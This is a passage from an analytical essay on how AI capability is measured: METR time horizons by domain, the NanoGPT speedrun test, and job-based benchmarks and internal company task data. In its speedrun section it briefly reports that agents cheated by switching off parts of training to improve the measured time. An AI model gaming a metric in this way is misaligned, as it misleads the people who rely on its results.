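Greenblatt sees the large drop between the first and second rows. If a shortage of rewards were the main handicap, the drop should come between the second and third, where developers can no longer score the work. The earlier drop suggests that agents mainly have trouble recognising their own mistakes without a test. That looks more like a missing ability than a lack of scorable tasks, though practice might still improve it, and nobody has measured the three groups systematically.

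Greenblatt thinks that taste and judgement, meaning the ability to make sensible choices in cases that aren't straightforward, improve much more slowly than other agentic skills. He suggests that a model acquires them mostly from its initial training on text or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that they don't carry over well between fields. If he is right, the two explanations partly overlap. More practice would help, but each field would need its own, and where work is hard to check, progress would depend on slower improvements in the underlying model.

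### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that something more basic is missing. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he described spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his own work, such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. They did a passable job but did not get better at it. A human assistant would learn his preferences, notice what had failed and pick up small improvements over months. A model starts each session with only the notes someone has written for it.

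Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. Nobody could learn the instrument this way, however good the notes were. He guessed that by about 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

In the interview where he criticised reinforcement learning, Karpathy told Patel that models lack continual learning, meaning that they don't retain what they learn in use. He expected it to take about a decade to develop agents useful enough to work like employees. He based this partly on his experience writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot. Coding agents kept misreading his unusual design and pushing it towards the standard solutions they had learned from the web.

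Both men later revised parts of their views. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming by hand in November but left about 80% of it to agents in December. Coding agents had therefore become far more useful to him within weeks, without any solution to continual learning. In a December 2025 essay on AI progress, Patel expected companies to release early forms of on-the-job learning within a year, but thought that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

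In the same essay, Patel objected to the training-gap strategy itself. He described a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said this would be easy to train for. Patel replied that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small judgements, so it would not be worthwhile to build a training set for each. He argued that people are useful because they can learn these things from a few examples, and that if AI systems could do the same, companies would have little reason to spend so much on practice tasks for particular programs.

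The argument may be right about jobs, but it can't explain why horizons differ between tests. The system starts fresh on every task in AIME, METR's software suite and OSWorld, and the people whose completion times set the task lengths were mostly new to the tasks too. A model that learned from experience would therefore gain no advantage on these tests. The inability to learn would show up in comparisons with people who already know the work, such as the maintainers of METR's repository. A direct test would give an agent a series of related tasks in one organisation and measure whether it improved as much as a new employee between the first task and the fiftieth.

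### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR has begun to test judgement more directly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents METR's evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research, along with updated horizons. Some of the tasks had no obvious automatic check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

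Two months earlier, METR (2026) had used a similar test when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments with ratings of their quality. To do well, a model has to recognise a weak argument even when it is fluently written. A program can't check this the way it can check an AIME answer, though developers could still reward a model for agreeing with expert ratings.

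Poor results on these tasks could mean that models lack judgement, or that they have practised mainly on work with automatic rewards. The change over time is more informative. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR set the bar somewhat below usefulness. But if the ratings are consistent, models have improved at judgement too, with no sign of a plateau. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

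Records of everyday use inside AI companies raise more doubt about whether gains carry over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on their own staff's work with AI. He put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons he inferred from a general index of AI capabilities were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

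If models were missing an ability, we would expect slower growth on real work, among other things. But the long horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolated from an index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. The people who set the tasks also know their field and their code, and would finish the tasks much faster than METR's contractors. In March, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizons on internal company tasks and on METR's suite differed by only a factor of two or three. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because staff give harder work to a better model when they trust it.

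### A research problem with a perfect score

If agents lacked only practice on tasks that can be scored, they should do well at research whose result is a single number that software can measure. METR tested this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. Anyone can check a proposed improvement by timing a run, though small gains need repeated runs to rule out chance.

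METR introduced a new measure for the comparison, the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement, counting wages, the cost of running the AI and the computation used for experiments. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike a time horizon, the measure needs no pass mark, because it tracks how much improvement each additional dollar buys.

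To estimate the human effort, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. It also put the total human effort at about $250,000, but a 33-fold speedup requires about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. Early gains may have been much cheaper than later ones.

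The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have improved it by roughly 4%. The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" but described most of the others as adjustments to existing settings. In some runs the agents cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice.

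This result is harder to explain by a training gap than the results on the judgement tasks, because the score was objective and the agents could test their ideas as they worked, yet they still gained little. Greenblatt saw the same pattern on a research task that was easy to check but already well optimised. His agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking helps agents carry out a plan, but he thought they were mainly limited by their ability to find good ideas and decide which to pursue.

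How much agents can improve a project also depends on how optimised it already is. Volunteers had found most of the easy improvements before the agents began, and even the human experts told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. Agents have done better on a less thoroughly optimised project. In March 2026, Karpathy left an agent to experiment with nanochat for about two days, and it found about 20 changes that together cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

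*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and running machine-learning experiments. On four of its tasks, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, consistently achieved better results than people for less money, with human time priced at $119 an hour and a graphics processor at $2.50 an hour. People did not overtake the model at any budget tested, so it had no well-defined expenditure horizon. Human results varied widely, but there was no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would have put the experts ahead.

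METR's July study did not include Opus 5.5, which came out in September. *TasteVal* also measures progress from a naive baseline, whereas the speedrun agents had to improve on two years of other people's work. Either the better model or the easier starting point could explain why agents won on *TasteVal* but lost in the speedrun. The July result shows a weakness in the models of that time, but it isn't yet evidence of a plateau.

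## Whether the gap has narrowed since 2025

Every horizon in METR's July 2025 comparison is now out of date because models have improved so much since then. The gaps between domains may not have changed, though, since horizons can grow in every domain while the gaps stay the same. Whether a gap seems to shrink also depends on how one measures it.

### Ratio and lag

The simplest measure is the ratio of two horizons. If the best systems have a horizon of 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use, the ratio is 50. The lag is the number of months since the leading domain had the horizon that the trailing domain has now. If the leader's horizon doubles every d months, the two measures are related by a short formula:

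lag = d × log2(ratio)

A ratio of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the lag is about 23 months, or nearly two years.

If both horizons double every four months, they reach 800 and 16 minutes a year later. The difference between them has grown from about an hour and a half to 13 hours, but the ratio is still 50 and the lag still 23 months. With unequal doubling times, both measures change:

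| Leader doubles every | Follower doubles every | Ratio after a year, starting at 50 | Lag at the start | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 50 | 23 months | 23 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 100 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 25 | 23 months | 19 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 | 23 months | 11 months |

A one-month difference in doubling time doubles or halves the ratio between the two time horizons each year, depending on which is growing faster. If the ratio halved every year, a 50-fold gap would take more than five years to close.

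The lag can also shrink while the ratio stays the same. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, a 50-fold gap is a lag of more than three years. If the doubling time in both domains falls to four months, the lag drops to less than two years, though the gap is still 50-fold. A reported catch-up of a year may therefore reflect only faster progress in both domains.

The gap between contests and software is much smaller. Time horizons on either could have been two or three times longer than on the other without the July 2025 data showing it, a difference equivalent to a lag of four to six months.

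### Software horizons in 2026

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task suite. The table includes some of those estimates and two for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following month.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
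| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected in March | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The January estimates imply a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over the period since 2019, it was about 196 days.

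Some of this acceleration came from a change in the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old suite and 89 days with the new one, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, software time horizons appeared to grow about seventeenfold a year instead of tenfold. Anyone comparing them with a mathematics series on unchanged tasks could have mistaken that difference for a real change in the gap.

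The March correction was smaller. METR's software had mistakenly penalised steep slopes when fitting the curves, so the curves came out too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about as much as horizons grow in a little over a month. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from the 14.5 hours Aigazine had reported to just under 12.

The choice of tasks mattered more for Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by another 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Its high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the difference, which equals about three months of apparent progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

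By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. As Timothy B. Lee explains, METR can locate a horizon only if the model passes some tasks and fails others, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 13 times the lower end, a difference equal to about 15 months of growth at the recent rate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also noted on its page of current estimates that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon, which Naam gives as four hours for Mythos Preview, was less affected because METR had more tasks of that length.

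Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, after adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier series. An increase from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, is three and a half doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to derive a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. That estimate assumes that the earlier relationship between capability indices and horizons still holds, so it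 isn't an independent measurement.

A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, about the pace *METR Time Horizons* had estimated from the January data. The slowdown it forecast for 2026 or 2027 is not yet visible. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Random errors in these would partly cancel out, but if METR's staff tend to overestimate how long week-long projects take, every horizon at the top of the range is too long. METR had already warned that its longest tasks are probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are.

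### Mathematics scores near the ceiling

Mathematics has no comparable series of horizons, only scores. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) compared progress on software with progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of problems that take experts hours or days. The best FrontierMath score had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. Under METR's formula, that rise would make the horizon 3.6 times as long if the slope β is 0.6, and 1.9 times as long if it is 1.2. The software horizon grew slightly more than threefold between January and August, from about 40 minutes to over two hours. That is within the range for mathematics, so the two horizons could easily have been growing at the same rate.

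Mathematics scores then rose much faster. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, which Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as completely saturating the test. Astra later solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

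By the same conversion, the rise from 5% to 97.6% would lengthen a horizon about 2,000-fold at β = 0.6 and 47-fold at β = 1.2. A software horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 15-fold in the same 14 months. For the mathematics horizon to have grown no faster than that, β would have to be at least about 1.7, which is steeper than the 1.4 that METR's assumptions imply for LiveCodeBench.

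These figures are weak evidence that mathematics has pulled ahead of software since 2025, partly because the two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026 has 43. Epoch AI found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key can only lower a capable model's score, so the corrections probably produced some of the increase. The problems may also be about equally hard for models, however long they take people. In that case, a modest gain in ability could take a model from solving almost none of them to solving almost all.

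The level of the horizon is even less certain than its growth. If a typical Tier 4 problem takes an expert eight hours, a score of 97.6% gives a horizon of about 580 hours at β = 0.6 and 68 hours at β = 1.2. If it takes two hours, the figures are about 145 and 17 hours. Astra's software horizon of about 40 hours is within that range, so the score doesn't show which domain has the longer horizon. A single problem also has a large effect this close to a perfect score. Solving 42 of the 43 problems instead of 41 multiplies the horizon by 2.3 at β = 0.6 and by 1.5 at β = 1.2.

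Harder problems don't solve this, because the next step up is open research problems, where human time has no agreed meaning. AI systems have now proved many such results, but no human had done so before them, so there is no successful human attempt to time. The age of a conjecture is a poor substitute, because a problem open for 60 years may have had a few weeks of serious attention or several careers' worth. METR's adjustment for human failures doesn't help either, because it divides the time people spend by their success rate, which is zero for an open problem.

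### Later horizons for mathematics

Holmes and Schmitt's work on Project Euler is the closest thing to a new estimate of the mathematics horizon for models that can reason and run code. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's mathematics horizon at between about a third and three times the length of its software horizon, depending on which solvers serve as the reference. This result is no more decisive than the overlapping horizons of July 2025.

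A second set of horizons, from September 2026, covers contests and question sets but measures performance without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) describes a test in which the model had to give its final answer immediately. The test used 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. On 897 competition mathematics questions, Astra answered 77% correctly, up from 39% for GPT-5.5. The fitted horizon was about 15 minutes, but resampling the data gave a median of 24 minutes and an interval of 17 to 41. The fitted value falls outside that interval, so even this relatively well-behaved result is approximate. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes for mathematics under the same restriction.

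The software agent can write out its reasoning, run its code and correct itself for hours, while the model in the mathematics test could do none of this. Astra's working week is about 100 times longer than these minutes, but that does not mean software is now 100 times ahead of mathematics.

The same experiment shows that a horizon is hard to estimate when a model has solved nearly everything. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitting one curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The experimenters then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which success hardly varied gave 9 minutes. Their best estimate was 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that the assumption about the imaginary tasks needed evidence, since it conflicts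 with the curve fitted to the real ones. The experimenters agreed that this is a serious limitation and that they need real benchmarks with longer problems.

GPQA Diamond gave no usable time horizon. Astra answered 89% of its questions correctly even without written reasoning, and the interval for its horizon ran from 11 hours to far beyond the length of any task in the suite. For Codeforces programming contest problems, the interval was 10 to over 1,000 hours.

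Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is closer to a common scale, though it isn't measured in minutes. It combines scores from many benchmarks, and Epoch also produces separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

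These scores can be roughly converted into a ratio of time horizons and a lag. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the general index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, and Epoch AI puts growth on that index at 14 points a year. If both figures also apply to the separate versions, Astra's six-point difference is a ratio of 2.3 and a lag of about five months. The three-point difference between the mathematics record and Fable 5.1's software score is a ratio of 1.5 and a lag of less than three months. But a point in mathematics may not represent the same amount of progress as a point in software. One model's strengths may also reflect its developer's priorities, and a difference on one date can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

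No like-for-like comparison of mathematics and software horizons has therefore followed the one from July 2025.

### A closing, constant or different gap

METR found no clear lead for mathematics over software in mid-2025, so there was no established gap to narrow, and mathematics has, if anything, improved faster since then. Computer use has at best kept pace with software, despite a large rise in OSWorld scores. The rise between May 2025 and March 2026 implies that the horizon doubled about every four months at β = 0.6, about the same rate as software, and every eight or nine months at β = 1.2.

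A constant gap is the simplest reading of the older data. METR still describes progress in other domains as similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. However, this description comes from the 2025 comparison, so it can't show that growth rates have stayed similar since. METR's interval for the software doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of about fivefold to elevenfold a year. With that much uncertainty, the ratio between horizons in different domains could be doubling every year without anyone noticing.

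The important division may now be between work that a program can check and work that it can't, rather than between mathematics and software. A program can check both a proof in Lean and software with good tests. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. The judgement tasks in METR's November update support the division between checkable and uncheckable work, because models did poorly on them while their software horizons kept growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

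iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal figures for different kinds of research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Such code is easier to test than most answers to technical questions, so although ease of checking may matter a great deal, it clearly isn't the only difference between the work agents do well and the work they do badly. The tasks also differ in length, which could explain part of the pattern.

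The OpenAI figures also allow a rough check on whether real work is falling further behind the benchmarks. Between March and the autumn, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The slope of a curve through the two points for each date fell from about 0.69 to 0.46. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6, while METR's reported trend would give a factor of four or five over seven or eight months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 1.3 times.

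This may help explain why opinions differ so much. Faisal reports that Naam, who uses the 80% horizon, finds that the gap between real work and extrapolated benchmarks has roughly tripled since June. At the 50% horizon, the gap seems to be growing more slowly. Agents are succeeding at more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on the short ones. However, two points per date are weak evidence for a curve, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, these figures understate the true growth rate.

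On this evidence, the least likely of the three accounts is that mathematics had a large lead and software has since been closing it. The best-supported description of current models is that their performance differs between checkable and uncheckable work. It is much less certain whether that difference is growing, because METR has only a few judgement tasks.

### Data that would decide

To compare mathematics with software, researchers would need to run the same models on both at two or more dates, publish the result for every task, and time people of comparable skill under the same rules. Both sets of tasks would need enough problems that are still too hard for the best models. New problems that take experts several days could meet this need in mathematics, as long as some experts solve them under timed conditions before any model tries them.

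Even a careful study could take years to detect a change in the gap. Suppose that each horizon is accurate to within a factor of two, as METR's often are, and that the errors are independent. The ratio of two horizons is then accurate to within a factor of about 2.7, and the change in that ratio between two dates to within a factor of four. If the ratio doubled every year, the change would take two years to become detectable. Using the same tasks on both dates would shorten this period, because errors in the human times would largely cancel out. But the tasks would have to be hard enough at the start to remain useful at the end, which is difficult because software horizons have recently been growing tenfold a year.

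For computer use, the missing data are easier to collect. Results for each OSWorld task from models released since 2024 would show how steeply success falls with task length, and so whether the ratio of computer-use to software time horizons has changed. All the results would have to use the same version of the benchmark and the same step limit.

Comparing checkable and uncheckable work would require pairs of tasks that take people equally long and call for similar knowledge. The agent would have tests to run as it worked on one task in each pair. Experts would judge the result of the other without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work. If successive models' time horizons grew equally fast on both kinds of task, their weaker judgement would only delay them by a fixed time on the tasks without tests. If they improved only where they had tests, the ratio of their horizon on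 checkable tasks to their horizon on uncheckable ones would keep rising, and longer software horizons would be an increasingly poor guide to how well models do work without tests.

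## Which tests better predict the automation of jobs

A company considering giving work to AI may want to know which model would do it best, how often that model would succeed, or when models will be good enough to change how many people the company needs. A test that helps with one of these questions may be little help with the others. For most computer-based work, agentic tests are probably a better guide than contests and question sets when choosing between models of similar strength. Records of real use and tests made from paid work are better than any of these for estimating how often a model would succeed. No test of a model can predict when staffing needs will change, because much of what delays that change happens outside the tasks.

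### Ranking models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index on this pattern. Ho and colleagues, who describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assume that one number can represent a model's capability and another a benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but D comes from the models' scores rather than from human time. Epoch AI finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. C is what statisticians call a common factor, a number that accounts for much of the variation in many different scores.

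Newer models have had more computing power and more training of almost every kind, so their scores on different tests rise together. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but it doesn't help identify the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. A strong common factor in test scores therefore doesn't show that mathematics tests predict office work as well as agentic tests do.

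To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model's mathematics score is its general ability plus a separate skill at mathematics, and its agentic score is its general ability plus a separate skill at agentic work. Its performance in an office job depends on general ability, agentic skill and luck. The two skills and luck each have a variance of 1.

| Models compared | Variance of general ability | Correlation of job performance with mathematics score | Correlation of job performance with agentic score |
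|---|---|---|---|
| Models from several years | 9 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| The current best models | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

Both tests look like excellent predictors across several years of models, and with only ten models, chance could easily hide which is better. A buyer choosing among the current leading models would do far better using the agentic test. The example assumes that the job depends on agentic ability. If it depended on mathematical ability instead, the last two columns would swap.

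*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) examined the variation in benchmark scores that remained after accounting for general capability. The main remaining pattern separated models that were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end, hence the name. Epoch AI's separate indices for 2026 show the same division. GPT-6 Astra holds the mathematics record, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores three points higher in software engineering, so someone choosing between the two for software work by their mathematics scores would pick the model that is weaker at software engineering.

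These differences are small compared with the gap between a 2024 model and a 2026 model, so almost any hard benchmark will show which of those two is better. The remaining variation is also measured only with benchmarks, so it shows that mathematics and agentic work are partly separate skills, but not which matters more in a given job.

A common factor also doesn't mean that AI gains different skills at the same time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a forecaster in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition scores by two years, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start improving quickly after 2016. By 2018, language models had passed the human score on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

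### Success rates on paid work

Several research groups have built tests from the work people do in their jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animation, architectural drawings, product design and data analysis. MIT's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses text-based tasks derived from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves.

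| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | More than 3,000 |
| Human time | About 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 | From minutes to days |
| Judges | Professionals in the field, who don't know which work came from AI | Trained evaluators, who take the view of a reasonable client | Workers in the occupation |
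| Standard | Preferred to a professional's work, or tied with it | At least as good as the freelancer's work | Good enough to use, at a minimal level |
| Result in 2025 | 48% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5% for the best agent, Manus | About 65% on tasks of three to four hours |

The results range from 2.5% to 65%, so knowing that a test uses "real work" isn't enough to infer a success rate. Task length explains little of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A fall from 48% to 2.5% would require tasks about 60 times as long at a slope β of 0.6, or about 8 times as long at a slope of 1.2. The average freelance project took people only about four times as long as the average GDPval task. The kind of work is a more likely cause. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while many freelance projects end in a video, an audio recording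 or a 3D model, which the agent has to watch, listen to or look at to judge its quality. The gap therefore resembles the one between text and screens in METR's comparison.

The standards also differ. GDPval measures how often a model's work wins or ties against one professional's, and an equally good colleague would also win or tie at least half the time. A model could reach 50% by matching people on every task or by doing half of them very well and failing the rest, a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer. Each GDPval task also comes with a full brief and the necessary files, and the model has one chance to respond, so the task resembles a long exam question, although the answer is a piece of work rather than a number.

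In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied on 83% of GDPval comparisons. Scores on the Remote Labor Index had barely moved by then, with the best agent at about 4% in February. Newer models have probably done better. In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos would complete under 20% of the index's freelance projects, and perhaps under 10%. Even 20% would be far below what a reader might expect of a model with a software horizon of 16 hours.

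Rankings on work can also differ from rankings on benchmarks. When GDPval came out, GPT-5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 on AIME and had the longer software horizon, yet the professionals preferred Opus 4.1's work, partly for its layout and formatting, which don't affect scores on mathematics problems or METR's agentic tasks. The first ranking on the Remote Labor Index is less informative because the scores were so close. Manus completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five, and GPT-5 completed four.

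The MIT study is the only one of these that relates success to task length across many occupations. It compares two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them, then does the same with longer tasks. In a "rising tide", success improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. From more than 17,000 ratings by workers, the researchers concluded that the rising tide fits the data much better. On tasks that take people three to four hours, success rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

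The horizon is a misleading summary of progress when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. The increase from 50% to 65% is a gain of 0.62 in log-odds. If β, the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles, is 0.6, the horizon doubled once in those 15 months. If β is 0.15, the same gain equals four doublings, or about one every three and a half months. An employer with a backlog of four-hour tasks would see the same improvement in both cases, so the success rate at a fixed length is more useful to them than the horizon. The researchers estimated that, if the trend continued, models would succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. That forecast is for work of minimally sufficient quality, and they expected a higher standard to take several more years.

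Question sets are a poor guide to how well AI systems do research, even in science, the field that GPQA covers. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the best GPQA accuracy reached 93% in 2025, above the 81.2% of expert validators. Yet the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, where they have to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research skills, the best system scored 38.8%, less than half the 83.5% scored by people with PhDs.

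Agentic tests with a clear score can mislead in the same way about open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

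Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that the work came from AI and may have favoured their own approach. The experiment is more useful for showing how the agents failed. Their automated reviews had found many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A benchmark that rewards steady improvement on a fixed measure would rarely test whether agents change course when a review finds problems.

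### Real tasks inside AI companies

Since September 2026, AI companies have also published results from their own staff's work. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and to estimate how long a person would have taken. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

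OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update, focuses on tasks agents completed on their own. Its success rates for March and October give a rough time horizon if each task in the two-to-four-hour band is assumed to take three hours and each task in the four-to-eight-hour band is assumed to take six.

In October, the success rate was 46% on three-hour tasks (log-odds of −0.16) and 35% on six-hour tasks (−0.62). Doubling the task length therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.46, which is the slope β. The 50% horizon is 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35 doublings shorter than three hours, or about 2.4 hours. The 80% horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39, is another three doublings shorter, or about 18 minutes. The same steps give the figures for March.

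| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at about 3 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at about 6 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 0.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The curve became flatter because agents improved more, in log-odds, on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

The 80% horizons are very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because they are far shorter than any task in either band. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes. At 40%, it would be about two minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.9 and 2.6 hours in both cases, so it is by far the more reliable figure.

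Success depended on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for inference code, which runs and serves models. iXBT also reports 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. If a project needed one task each of monitoring, launching and inference code, and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete all three without help about 7% of the time. An average success rate would give a poor idea of how much of that project still needed a person.

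### Benchmark horizons and real ones

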